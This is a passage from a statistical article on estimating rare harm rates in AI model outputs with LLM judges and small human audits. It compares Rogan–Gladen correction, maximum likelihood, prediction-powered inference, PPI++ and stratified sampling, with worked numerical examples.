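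|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example judge | 1% | 10% | 1.00% | 1.09% | 152,000 |
| AI Security Leaderboard | 2.3% | 23.6% | 2.30% | 2.37% | 345,000 |
| MLCommons v1.0 | 37.9% | 16.4% | 37.90% | 37.95% | 3.6 million |

A check on 400 examples is too small to correct the judge's count when harm is this rare. Even if all 400 had been harmless, the margin on the leaderboard's 2.3% false positive rate would be about ±1.5 points, fifteen times a harm rate of 0.1%. The judge is still useful for jailbreak tests, where an attack that succeeds 40% of the time would be scored at about 32%, and correcting for the judge's errors is well worth doing. But if a developer runs the same judge on a model that almost always refuses, the two or three percent it flags could be false positives rather than harm.

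Lowering the judge's false positive rate helps more than measuring it more precisely. If the example judge's rate were 0.1%, the 95% margin from an audit of 1,000 would shrink from about ±0.70 points to about ±0.23. That is still slightly wider than the ±0.20 from the human labels alone, but no longer several times wider.

### Error rates from a different set of outputs

When positives are scarce, the judge's error rates can be measured on a validation set that is half harmful and half harmless. In theory this works, because neither error rate depends on the proportion of harmful outputs in the set. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation where half the test items are positive and the proportion of positives in the human-labelled set varies from 25% to 75%. Of the corrections they compare, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased across that range.

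The simulation's key assumption is that the judge's chance of an error depends only on whether the output is harmful. But real harmless outputs vary widely. In a jailbreak set, many are refusals of dangerous requests or half-compliant answers full of alarming words, while in live traffic most are recipes, code and homework. The harmful outputs in a validation set may also be mostly blatant cases that any judge would catch, while those in live traffic may be subtler.

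For example, suppose a judge flags 5% of harmless outputs on sensitive subjects and 0.5% of other harmless outputs. If 11% of harmless traffic concerns sensitive subjects, the overall false positive rate is about 1%, as in the example population. A validation set in which half the harmless outputs concern sensitive subjects would give an estimate of 2.75%. With that figure, the formula gives an estimated harm rate of −1.9%.

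Even an error rate measured on the right traffic can become outdated if the traffic changes, though the judge stays the same. If sensitive subjects grew from 11% to 13% of harmless traffic, the false positive rate would rise by 0.09 percentage points. An evaluator still using the old rate would report that harm had doubled to 0.2%, when only the subjects users discussed had changed.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a failure of this kind. Two judges graded answers that the language models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. Fiedler measured each judge's quality by Youden's index, $s-f$, which is the denominator of the correction. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both kinds of output equally often.

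In mathematics, Mistral Large's index as a judge was 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's, a difference that could be chance. In biology, it was almost unable to spot Gemma's mistakes but moderately good at spotting Qwen's, with indexes of 0.09 and 0.38. The 95% interval for that difference excluded zero by a wide margin. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed a similar gap in biology, with 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's.

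In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same judge error rates for both models led to a high-confidence negative estimate of a difference in accuracy that was actually positive. The same mistake could occur when someone measures a judge's errors on one model's outputs and applies them to the next release. The judges assessed correctness, though, and the harm rates of two models may not show the same pattern.

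### Multiplying the raw rate by precision

Some evaluators skip the formula, have people read a sample of the flagged outputs, and multiply the raw rate by the share that turn out to be harmful. In the example population, the product is $1.089\% \times 8.3\% = 0.09\%$. This is the share of outputs that are both harmful and flagged. It leaves out the 100 harmful outputs that the judge missed, which can't be found by reading more flagged outputs.

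The shortfall is only a tenth here because the judge has 90% sensitivity. With 50% sensitivity, the product would be half the true rate. Dividing the product by sensitivity would correct the shortfall, but that again requires sensitivity, which the audit cannot estimate.

Precision also depends on how common harm is, so it must be estimated from the traffic under study. On a validation set that is half harmful, the example judge has a precision of 98.9%. Multiplying the raw rate by that figure would give 1.08%, which is almost no correction. The method's strength is that it doesn't use the false positive rate, the main source of error in the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

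### When the judge barely discriminates

The correction divides by Youden's index, $s-f$, so a low index magnifies all other errors. Dividing by the example's index of 0.89 multiplies an error in the false positive rate by about 1.1, while an index of 0.1 would multiply it by ten. Fiedler shows that reusing error rates from another model causes a bias that grows in proportion to $1/(s-f)$, and that this affects any method relying on shared error rates. The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate grows in proportion to $1/(s-f)^2$.

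In simulations where two models' true accuracies differed by five percentage points, Fiedler set the judge's index at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. When the gap between the indices reached 0.3, the comparison based on shared error rates had more bias and worse coverage than the uncorrected judge. Prediction-powered inference, which needs fresh labels for each model, performed much better.

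Fiedler recommends reporting the index for each model, with an interval, before trusting any corrected estimate. Two models should not share error rates if the interval for the difference between them excludes zero. Sharing might still be wrong when the interval includes zero, since a small audit often cannot detect a difference.

This advice is sound for accuracy scores in the middle of the range but is not enough for rare harm. The example judge has an index of 0.89, far better than any in the MMLU-Pro study, yet its corrected estimates are still nearly worthless. A judge that catches only half the harmful outputs but wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 has an index of 0.50. By the variance formula above, its margin from an audit of 1,000 would be ±0.23 points, a third of the example judge's. At low harm rates, the false positive rate relative to the harm rate is a far better guide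 to a judge's usefulness than the index.

### Maximum likelihood, with and without bounds

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the audit to estimate the judge's error rates, but doesn't use the share of positives in the audit, which is itself an estimate of the harm rate. An audit with one positive in 1,000 makes a harm rate of 2% very unlikely, regardless of the judge's count.

Maximum likelihood uses both kinds of evidence. Each audited output falls into one of four groups, with these probabilities:

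| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $\theta s$ | $\theta(1-s)$ |
| Harmless | $(1-\theta)f$ | $(1-\theta)(1-f)$ |

The judge flags an unaudited output with probability $q$, which depends on the same three unknowns, $\theta$, $s$ and $f$. The estimates are the values that make all the observed counts, audited and unaudited, jointly most probable.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* derives how much this gains. When the judged set is much larger than the audit, the variance of the estimate is that of human labels alone, multiplied by $1-\rho^2$. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and judge labels, and

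$$\rho^2 = \frac{(s-f)^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{q(1-q)}.$$

For the example judge, $\rho^2$ is 0.073, so a million judge labels reduce the variance by about 7%, as much as auditing 79 more outputs would. The method avoids the damage that the Rogan–Gladen correction does, but the judge adds very little. These results are for large samples, and an audit with one positive has too few positives to count as one.

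If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the variance in the same analysis would fall by a factor of about 74, and the 95% margin would shrink to roughly ±0.02 points. Nearly all the value of the judge's labels therefore depends on knowing its error rates, especially its false positive rate.

Constrained maximum likelihood can provide some of that value by restricting $s$ and $f$ to plausible ranges. *Boundedly Bad Judges* uses 75% credible intervals, calculated from the audit itself with uniform priors. These ranges add no new information about the judge. They limit how far the estimates of $s$ and $f$ can vary, but they introduce some bias if the true values lie outside them, which will often happen with 75% intervals. The paper's theory covers fixed values of $s$ and $f$, not ranges calculated from the same labels as the estimate.

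In the example audit, such ranges are not very informative. With ten false alarms among 999 harmless outputs, the range for the false positive rate is about 0.7% to 1.5%. At 90% sensitivity, the raw rate is then compatible with any harm rate from 0% to about 0.4%. With no positives, the equal-tailed range for sensitivity is 12.5% to 87.5%, which is just the middle three quarters of the prior and happens to exclude the true value of 90%.

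An evaluator could instead take the ranges from another source, such as a larger audit of last month's traffic. That would add information if the judge and the traffic had stayed the same. But the paper shows that, for fixed values of $s$ and $f$, an error in $f$ biases the result $(1-\theta)/\theta$ times as much as an equal error in $s$. In the example population, that ratio is 999.

On two datasets of real text, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe responses from a language model, constrained maximum likelihood had up to about 9% lower mean squared error than the best comparable methods. Making separate estimates for outputs where the judge was more confident and those where it was less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

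The simulations tested failure rates only down to 1%, ten times the example rate, and the method did poorly there. With an excellent judge (99% sensitivity, 1% false positive rate) and 100 human labels, the average estimate over 1,000 runs was 1.8%, with a root mean squared error of 7.7 percentage points. Counting positives among 100 human labels, with no judge, would have an error of 1.0 point. An average this close to the truth with an error this large suggests that most runs were reasonable and a few went badly wrong. At a true rate of 2%, with the same judge and number of labels, the method's error was 1.2 points, better than the 1.4 from counting. The error can therefore rise sharply with a small drop in the failure rate, and the example rate of 0.1% is well below the rate at which it did.

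### Testing whether harm is below a limit

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether the harm rate is below some limit $\alpha$. *Noisy but Valid* starts from the hypothesis that the rate is at least $\alpha$ and rejects it only if there is enough evidence against it. The test uses the estimated $s$ and $f$ to convert $\alpha$ into a raw rate, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty in $s$, $f$ and the model's measured raw rate. The model passes if its raw rate is below the resulting threshold.

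In an audit with one flagged positive and ten false alarms, a harm limit of 0.5% converts to a raw rate of 1.50%. Subtracting the safety margin of 0.52 percentage points for a 5% error level means the model needs a raw rate below 0.98% to pass. Its actual raw rate is 1.09%, so it fails, although its harm rate is one fifth of the limit. The lowest limit it could pass is about 0.61%. The human labels alone would do better, since one positive in 1,000 gives a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound of 0.47%.

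*Noisy but Valid* gives a condition under which the judge-based test has the better chance of passing a safe model. For the example judge and a limit of 0.2%, the condition requires $(s-f)^2$ to exceed about 10, which is impossible because $(s-f)^2$ can't exceed 1.

The safety margin has a flaw when positives are scarce. It is supposed to grow as the number of human labels shrinks, but part of it depends on $\hat s(1-\hat s)$, where $\hat s$ is the estimated sensitivity. With a single positive, $\hat s$ is either 0 or 1, so the product is zero. The test then makes no allowance for uncertainty about sensitivity, even though one positive gives almost no information about it. With no positives, the margin is undefined.

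The paper's error guarantee does not cover this case either. It limits how often an unsafe model passes to the chosen level, say 5%, plus a remainder that shrinks with the square root of the number of positives. With only one positive, the remainder may be so large that the limit is meaningless. *Noisy but Valid* says that its approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggests exact binomial bounds as a future remedy.

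An example in the paper's appendix shows how a small audit can mislead the test. A language model classified tweets as toxic or not, and a LLaMA judge flagged classifications as wrong. The true error rate was 41%. In one sample of 25 human labels, the judge appeared to have a false positive rate of 53%. This made most of its flags look spurious, and the test wrongly put the error rate below 30%. In three other samples of 25, the same judge's estimated false positive rate was 0%, 8% and 16%. The samples were chosen to illustrate disagreements between methods, so they are not typical, but the estimates varied this much even though positives were plentiful in this task.

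The main simulations used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and true failure rates between 1% and 50%. In that range, the test kept the false pass rate near 5% and, with a good judge, outperformed human labels alone. Versions of prediction-powered inference usually outperformed the test. These results fall far short of showing that any of these methods can certify a harm rate below 0.2%.

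*Noisy but Valid* also tries restricting the estimated error rates to ranges that the evaluator supplies from outside knowledge. This let more safe models pass, especially with fewer than 50 human labels, but the paper warns that wrong ranges can let unsafe models through. The tighter ranges in its experiments put both error rates within 1%, 2.5% or 5% of their true values. For the example judge, even the 5% range would require knowing that the false positive rate is between 0.95% and 1.05%. The raw rate would then narrow the harm rate to between 0.04% and 0.16%. That would be very useful, but estimating the false positive rate that precisely takes 150,000 human labels.

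## Prediction-powered inference when positives are scarce

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate, which a small audit cannot measure well. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs neither. The evaluator averages the human label minus the judge label over the audit and adds the result to the judge's raw rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method for scientists with a few careful measurements and many machine predictions, in fields such as proteomics and astronomy. Its simplest form is much older, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator.

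### The raw rate plus a correction

Suppose the judge labels all $N$ outputs and people label a random $n$ of them. The PPI estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audit}} (Y_i - J_i).$$

The sum over all outputs gives the raw rate. In the sum over the audit, an output counts as −1 if the judge flagged it wrongly, +1 if the judge missed a harm, and 0 if the human and the judge agree. The estimate is therefore the raw rate, minus the share of audited outputs that are false flags, plus the share that are missed harms. In the example population, an audit with ten false flags and no missed harms gives $1.089\% - 1.000\% = 0.089\%$.

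Over repeated random audits, the human labels average $\theta$ and the judge's labels average $q$, so the correction averages $\theta - q$. Adding it to the raw rate $q$ gives an estimate that averages $\theta$. The estimate is therefore unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, though a judge that flagged outputs by tossing a coin would make it very noisy.

The argument needs a random audit (one that samples some outputs more often than others needs weights) and a judge that nobody has adjusted using the audit's labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses this independence, which is easy to lose in practice. Suppose an evaluator reads the ten false flags, rewrites the judge's prompt until all ten disappear, and runs the new judge on the million outputs. The rewrite only halves the false positive rate in the rest of the traffic, to 0.5%. The raw rate is now 0.59%,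 but the judge and the audit labels no longer disagree, so the correction is zero. The evaluator reports 0.59%, almost six times the true rate, with an interval from 0.57% to 0.60%. A fresh audit would have exposed the remaining false flags.

### Ten times the variance of human labels alone

The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)f + \theta(1-s) - (q-\theta)^2}{n} + \frac{q(1-q)}{N}.$$

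The fraction over $n$ comes from the audit, and its numerator is the variance of $Y-J$. The fraction over $N$ is the sampling error of the raw rate, which is negligible with a million outputs. In the audit fraction's numerator, $(1-\theta)f$ is the share of outputs that the judge falsely flags (0.999%), and $\theta(1-s)$ is the share that are harmful but missed (0.01%). False flags therefore account for about 99% of the disagreement between the judge and the readers.

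With 1,000 labels, PPI has a standard error of 0.32 percentage points, even though the judge is right about 98.99% of outputs. Counting positives and ignoring the judge gives a standard error of 0.10 points. PPI's variance is ten times as large, so it needs 10,000 human labels to match the precision of counting with 1,000. An audit of 1,000 outputs contains ten false flags from the judge on average, give or take three, and each one moves the estimate by 0.1 points, which is as large as the harm rate itself.

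PPI improves on counting only if $Y-J$ varies less than $Y$. When harm is rare, this requires $f < \theta s$, which means more than half of the judge's flags must be correct. In the example, one in twelve flags is correct, and at 90% sensitivity the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

If the audit contains no positives and the judge wrongly flags ten of its items, PPI's estimate is 0.089%, with a normal 95% interval of −0.53% to 0.71%. The exact interval from the same human labels alone is 0% to 0.37%.

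A positive that the judge flagged has no effect on the correction, because the human and judge labels match. If the audit contains ten false flags and five flagged positives, PPI gives the same estimate and interval as it does for the clean audit. But judging by the human labels alone, the harm rate is probably well above 0.1%, since five positives in 1,000 give an exact interval from 0.16% to 1.16%.

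In the example, PPI's interval covers the true harm rate about 93% of the time, close to the intended 95%, because ten false flags are enough for the normal approximation to work reasonably well. But about two in five audits give a negative estimate, and the interval is too wide to be much use when the harm rate is 0.1%.

### Audits in which the judge and the readers never disagree

A judge with far fewer false flags avoids this noise but can make the intervals much too narrow. If a judge catches only half the harmful outputs and wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, five of every six flags are correct, so PPI's standard error falls to 0.077 points, below the 0.10 from counting.

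However, 55% of random audits of 1,000 would contain no disagreement between this judge and the readers. The correction and its estimated variance are then both zero. The estimate is the judge's raw rate of 0.06%, with an interval from about 0.055% to 0.065%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%. The interval's coverage is therefore at most 45%. The judge misses 500 of the 1,000 harmful outputs, and most audits of this size contain none of those 500.

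Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove that the interval reaches its stated coverage as both the audit and the judged set grow without limit. An audit with no disagreements is very far from that large-sample case. The paper also gives versions for finite samples.

### Giving each flag a smaller weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduce the damage from a poor judge by multiplying its contribution by a factor $\lambda$:

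$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audit}} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} J_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audit}} J_i\right).$$

The bracket compares the share of flags in the whole population with the share in the audit. If the audit's share is lower, the audit probably contains too few positives as well, so the estimate moves up. Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge, and $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI. The estimate is unbiased for any $\lambda$ chosen without looking at the audit.

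When the judged set is very large, the variance is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta) - 2\lambda\,\theta(s-q) + \lambda^2 q(1-q)}{n}.$$

Here $\theta(s-q)$ is the covariance between the human and judge labels. The variance is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\theta(s-q)}{q(1-q)},$$

which is 0.083 in the example. For rare harm, $\lambda^*$ is almost the same as the judge's precision. PPI treats each flag as a whole harmful output, when only one flag in twelve is correct. PPI++ treats it as about a twelfth of one.

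### The sensitivity × precision limit

Putting $\lambda^*$ back into the formula shows the largest share of the variance that the judge can remove:

$$\frac{\theta(s-q)^2}{(1-\theta)\,q(1-q)} \approx \frac{\theta s^2}{q} = s \times \frac{\theta s}{q}.$$

The approximation holds when both harm and flags are rare, because $1-\theta$ and $1-q$ are then close to 1 and $s-q$ is close to $s$. The last fraction is the precision, so the largest reduction in variance is roughly sensitivity times precision.

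In the example, that is $0.9 \times 0.083$, or about 7%, and the standard error falls from 0.100 to 0.096 points. Maximum likelihood gives the same gain for this judge because, for yes/no labels, it has the same variance in large samples as the best-tuned PPI++. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves this, and also proves that no other well-behaved estimator using the same labels and assumptions does better.

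The evaluator needs a better judge to raise this limit, because labelling more outputs with the same judge or correcting the same flags more cleverly does not raise it. The table shows which improvements to the judge matter. Every row assumes a harm rate of 0.1% and an audit of 1,000 outputs, for which the estimate from counting positives has a standard error of 0.100 percentage points.

| Judge's sensitivity and false positive rate | Precision | Standard error of PPI (points) | Largest variance reduction from PPI++ | Chance of no disagreement in the audit |
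|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 1% (example) | 8.3% | 0.316 | 7% | under 0.01% |
| 100% and 1% | 9.1% | 0.314 | 9% | under 0.01% |
| 90% and 0.1% | 47% | 0.105 | 43% | 33% |
| 50% and 0.01% | 83% | 0.077 | 42% | 55% |
| 76.4% and 2.3% (AI Security Leaderboard) | 3.2% | 0.476 | 2% | under 0.01% |

Making the example judge perfectly sensitive would increase its 7% reduction by only two percentage points. Cutting its false positive rate tenfold would raise the reduction to 43%, equivalent to adding about 740 human labels. Using the AI Security Leaderboard's judge would be equivalent to adding about 24 labels, if its published error rates held here.

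These figures assume that the evaluator knows the best value of $\lambda$. In practice, PPI++ estimates it from the audit.

### The collapse at zero positives

PPI++ sets $\lambda$ by dividing the covariance between human and judge labels in the audit by the variance of the judge's labels, with a small adjustment for the size of the judged set. If the audit contains no positives, every human label is zero, so the covariance and the estimated $\lambda$ are also zero, however many outputs the judge flagged.

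With $\lambda = 0$, PPI++ reduces to counting positives, so a clean audit gives a 95% interval that contains only 0%, just as the normal interval for human labels does. Its coverage in the example therefore can't exceed 63%. For the same clean audit, ordinary PPI gives an interval from −0.5% to 0.7%, which is too wide to be useful, and tuning shrinks it to a single point that wrongly suggests the rate is known exactly.

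One positive prevents the collapse, but the interval is still poor. If the judge flagged that positive along with ten harmless outputs, the estimated $\lambda$ is 0.092, and the interval runs from about −0.09% to 0.29%. The normal interval without the judge runs from −0.10% to 0.30%. If the judge missed the positive, the estimated $\lambda$ is practically zero, and the two intervals are the same.

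*PPI++* says in its abstract that its confidence sets "always improve" on those from human labels alone, but its proof is for large samples. A zero-width interval is narrower than one from 0% to 0.37%, but it is not an improvement. Bayesian versions, such as those in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), add a prior, which matters most when the audit finds no positives.

### The cost of tuning on a small audit

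Even when the audit contains positives, PPI++ has to estimate $\lambda$ from very few of them. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this worsens the harm-rate estimate. It also examines when an audit too small to give a reliable harm rate can still be trusted to assess the judge.

A simple way to use the labels is to set $\lambda$ and estimate the rate from the whole audit. Cross-fitting instead splits the audit into halves, uses each half to set $\lambda$ for the other, and averages the two estimates. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but each $\lambda$ depends on only half the labels.

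If the human and judge labels followed a normal distribution, the simple version would beat human labels alone whenever the correlation between the two sets of labels exceeded $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, or $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$ with cross-fitting. For an audit of 1,000, these thresholds are 0.03 and 0.04, both far below the example judge's correlation of 0.27. By this rule, 16 human labels would be enough for the simple version and 32 for cross-fitting.

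But harm labels are yes or no, and almost all are no. Mani and colleagues also derive an exact variance for cross-fitting that holds for any label distribution. By their formula, PPI++ has about 10% more variance than counting positives in the example. It breaks even only at about 2,400 labels, roughly 75 times as many as the normal rule gives.

The estimated $\lambda$ depends on one or two outputs. About 64% of half-audits contain no correctly flagged positive, which makes the estimate zero or slightly negative. With exactly one correctly flagged positive, the estimate is about 0.18, more than twice the best value. The estimate is therefore nearly always badly wrong, either too low or too high.

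The break-even point has a simple form when harm is rare. If we drop the small terms from the exact formula, cross-fitted PPI++ starts to help when the expected number of correctly flagged positives in the audit exceeds

$$n\theta s > 2\,(1 + \text{precision}).$$

That is between two and four positives, depending on the judge. Passing this point brings only a small gain. With 10,000 labels, which would include about ten positives, PPI++ would reduce the variance in the example by less than 6%.

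A judge whose flags were unrelated to harm would increase the variance less than the example judge does. Mani and colleagues show that such a judge multiplies the variance by only $1 + 2/(n-2)$, a 0.2% increase for an audit of 1,000. The example judge increases it more because its correct flags are informative but rare, so the estimated $\lambda$ jumps whenever the audit includes one.

Using the same labels to choose $\lambda$ and to estimate the rate avoids splitting the audit but introduces a bias. In the example, the formula that Mani and colleagues derive gives a bias of −0.008 percentage points, so the average estimate is about 0.092% instead of 0.1%. An audit with an unusually large number of flagged positives tends to have both a high $\lambda$ and a higher flag rate than the population, so the correction lowers the estimate too much.

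That bias is small compared with the standard error. A worse problem is that the usual variance formula treats the estimated $\lambda$ as fixed in advance. Mani and colleagues prove that the resulting variance estimate can never exceed the one for human labels alone, even where the true variance is higher. The interval therefore looks at least as precise as it would without the judge, whether or not the judge helped.

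They tested this on a protein dataset with yes/no labels and predictions from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The predictions correlated well with the labels (0.81). In 50,000 simulated draws, the simple version's coverage fell to 87% with 20 labels, below that of both cross-fitting and human labels alone. Its point estimates did better, with a lower mean squared error than human labels alone once there were 10 labels. Cross-fitting needed 20. The rule for normally distributed labels would have put these thresholds at about 4 and 8.

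Mani and colleagues recommend that evaluators put plausible values for the judge's quality into the exact formula before deciding whether to use PPI++. For rare harm, evaluators must also guess the harm rate, but a rough guess is enough to show whether the audit will contain two correctly flagged positives or 200.

### PPI compared with error-rate correction

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. The advantage is small in the example, with standard errors of 0.316 points for PPI and 0.355 for Rogan–Gladen. Their ratio is very close to the judge's Youden index of 0.89. PPI does not divide by that index, and it also gives an estimate when the audit has no positives.

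Chen and colleagues confirmed this ranking in simulations with 2,000 items, of which people labelled about 20, 100 or 200. In the main results, the judge's sensitivity and specificity (the share of negatives it labels correctly) were equal, at 60%, 70% or 80%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. For the weakest judge, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

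They found the same pattern in real comparisons of chatbots, where a language model predicted which of two answers people had preferred. With about 41 to 49 human labels per comparison, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and had close to 90% coverage. PPI's were 35 to 44 points wide, and Rogan–Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide, which barely narrows the possible range of 0% to 100%.

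None of these settings closely resembles rare harm. The true rates in the simulations ran from 10% to 90%, and the chatbot win rates were all near 50%. The nearest case is a true rate of 10% with 20 human labels and a judge that is right 70% of the time. An audit of that size contains two positives on average and none about 12% of the time. The judge's correlation with the human labels is 0.25, close to the 0.27 in the example. With 100 labels at the same rate, the simulation would almost never include an audit without positives.

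Chen and colleagues' interval method also fails at very low rates. They calculate each interval on the log-odds scale and convert it back, which keeps both ends between 0% and 100%. But log-odds are undefined for estimates of zero or below. PPI gives a negative estimate in about two of every five audits of the example population, and PPI++ gives exactly zero whenever the audit is clean. When the PPI estimate is 0.089%, the method does produce a 95% interval, but its upper end is 48%.

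The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to count the positives that humans labeled. According to Chen and colleagues' formulas, the 80% judge is the only one with which PPI would beat counting, even at a true rate of 50%. When harm is rare, counting beats both methods unless the judge raises very few false flags.

### What a graded score adds

A yes/no flag treats every flagged output alike, although some are blatantly harmful and others only contain an alarming word. Many judges can give a score instead. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of harmful outputs among the outputs that receive it, so that 30% of outputs scored 0.3 are harmful.

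For a yes/no flag, PPI++ makes the best use of the judge's labels in large samples, because one factor can give flagged and unflagged outputs the right relative weight. For a graded score, Chen and colleagues show that the best method replaces each score with the probability of harm at that score. A single factor usually can't make that conversion. The estimator is then PPI with this calibrated score in place of $J$.

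For rare harm, the judge can remove at most a share of the variance roughly equal to the average calibrated score of the harmful outputs. With a yes/no flag, a share $s$ of harmful outputs (the sensitivity) gets a calibrated score equal to the precision, and the rest get almost zero, so the average is roughly $s \times \text{precision}$, which is the sensitivity × precision limit.

Suppose 600 of the example judge's 1,000 highest-scoring outputs are harmful, as are 300 of the other 9,890 outputs it flags. The calibrated scores are 0.60 for the top group, 0.03 for the other flagged outputs and 0.0001 for unflagged ones. The harmful outputs then have an average score of about 0.37, so the judge can remove 37% of the variance instead of 7%. The standard error falls to 0.079 points, which would take about 585 more labels to reach with human labels alone. The judge still flags the same outputs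 and misses the same 100 harmful ones.

The scores have to be calibrated, though. An uncalibrated score of 0.9 on thousands of harmless outputs adds nearly as much noise to PPI as a binary flag would. One positive is not enough to calibrate the scores, so the calibration has to use other labelled data, such as earlier audits. If those data are out of date, the estimate loses precision but stays unbiased, because the current audit still corrects the average.

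Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, similarly criticize PPI++ for giving every prediction the same weight, and note that its gains are often small in practice. Their method uses predictions only where they are informative. In one of their constructed examples, the predictions have no overall correlation with the truth, so PPI++ gains nothing from them, but using the predictions from only half the data reduces the variance. The estimate stays unbiased because the method applies the same filter to audited and unaudited outputs.

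For a harm judge, the filter might use the subject of the conversation. Suppose, as before, that sensitive subjects make up 11% of harmless traffic, and that the judge flags 5% of harmless outputs on those subjects and 0.5% of other harmless outputs. If all the harm occurs on sensitive subjects, ignoring flags elsewhere removes about 4,400 false flags. Precision rises from 8% to 14%, and the largest possible variance reduction rises from 7% to 13%. If some harm occurs on other subjects, the estimate still includes it through the human labels, but the gain is smaller.

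The simplest way to use outside data is to fix $\lambda$ in advance, for example from last month's audit. This avoids the drawbacks of tuning it on the current audit, and the value doesn't have to be accurate. In the example, any $\lambda$ between zero and about 0.165, which is twice the best value, gives a lower variance than counting positives.

The normal interval is unsafe when the audit is clean, even with a fixed $\lambda$ or a graded score. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.083 and ten false flags, the estimate from a clean audit is 0.007%, with a 95% interval from −0.04% to 0.06%. The interval no longer shrinks to a point, but it excludes the true rate of 0.1%, and would do so however many false flags the audit contained. Its width reflects only how much the number of false flags varies from one audit to the next. The larger source of uncertainty is whether the audit happens to include a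 harmful output, which can't be estimated from a clean audit because the human labels don't vary.

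## Auditing flagged outputs more often

The example judge removes at most 7% of the variance when an evaluator uses it to correct a random audit, but it can remove about 83% if the evaluator instead uses it to choose which outputs people read. A flagged output is about 800 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, so an audit that samples flagged outputs more often contains many more positives. The share of positives in such an audit is far above the harm rate, so the evaluator has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating that rate.

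### Weighting labels by inclusion probability

Before anyone reads anything, the evaluator sets the chance that each output enters the audit. If $\pi_i$ is this inclusion probability for output $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{audit}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each harmful output found in the audit by the inverse of its chance of selection. A harmful output with a one in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 if it is audited and as zero otherwise, so over repeated audits it counts as one on average. The same holds for every harmful output, so the estimated harm rate equals the true rate on average, whatever nonzero selection probabilities the evaluator chose.

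Every output must have some chance of being selected for the audit. If people read only flagged outputs, the estimate leaves out harmful outputs that weren't flagged, as it does when the raw rate is multiplied by precision. A very small chance of selection keeps the estimate unbiased but makes it vary widely from sample to sample. If an unflagged output with a one in 100,000 chance of selection were audited and found harmful, it would add ten percentage points to the estimate.

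The simplest design divides the outputs into two groups, or strata, and draws at random within each. Suppose people read $n_1$ of the $N_1$ flagged outputs and find $k_1$ positives, and read $n_0$ of the $N_0$ unflagged outputs and find $k_0$. The inclusion probabilities are $n_1/N_1$ and $n_0/N_0$, and the formula becomes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{N_1}{N}\cdot\frac{k_1}{n_1} + \frac{N_0}{N}\cdot\frac{k_0}{n_0}.$$

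Each term in the estimate is a stratum's share of all outputs multiplied by the share of its audited outputs that people labeled positive. The estimate does not use the judge's error rates, so a poor judge makes the strata less useful but does not bias the estimate.

Other fields use the same estimator for rare events. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Waymo's vehicle tests, where the harder problem is quantifying the uncertainty.

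### Dividing 1,000 labels between the strata

Let $W_1$ and $W_0$ be the shares of outputs that are flagged and unflagged, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the harm rates in the two strata. A single label from a stratum has a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{W_1^2\sigma_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{W_0^2\sigma_0^2}{n_0}.$$

One more label in stratum $i$ reduces the variance by about $(W_i\sigma_i/n_i)^2$. If this reduction is larger in one stratum, moving a label there from the other lowers the overall variance. The best division therefore makes the two reductions equal, which happens when $n_1$ and $n_0$ are proportional to $W_1\sigma_1$ and $W_0\sigma_0$. This is called Neyman allocation, and its variance is $(W_1\sigma_1 + W_0\sigma_0)^2/n$, where $n$ is the total number of labels.

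In the example population, $p_1$ is 8.26% and $p_0$ is 0.0101%, so $\sigma_1$ is 0.275 and $\sigma_0$ is 0.0101. Multiplying each $\sigma$ by its stratum's share of outputs gives 0.0030 for flagged outputs and 0.0099 for unflagged ones. About 232 of 1,000 labels should therefore go to flagged outputs and 768 to unflagged ones. The flagged outputs yield about 19 positives. The theoretical standard error is 0.041 percentage points, compared with 0.100 for a random audit, so the variance is about one-sixth as large.

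| Flagged / unflagged outputs read | Expected positives | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 / 989 (as in the population) | 1 | 0.096 |
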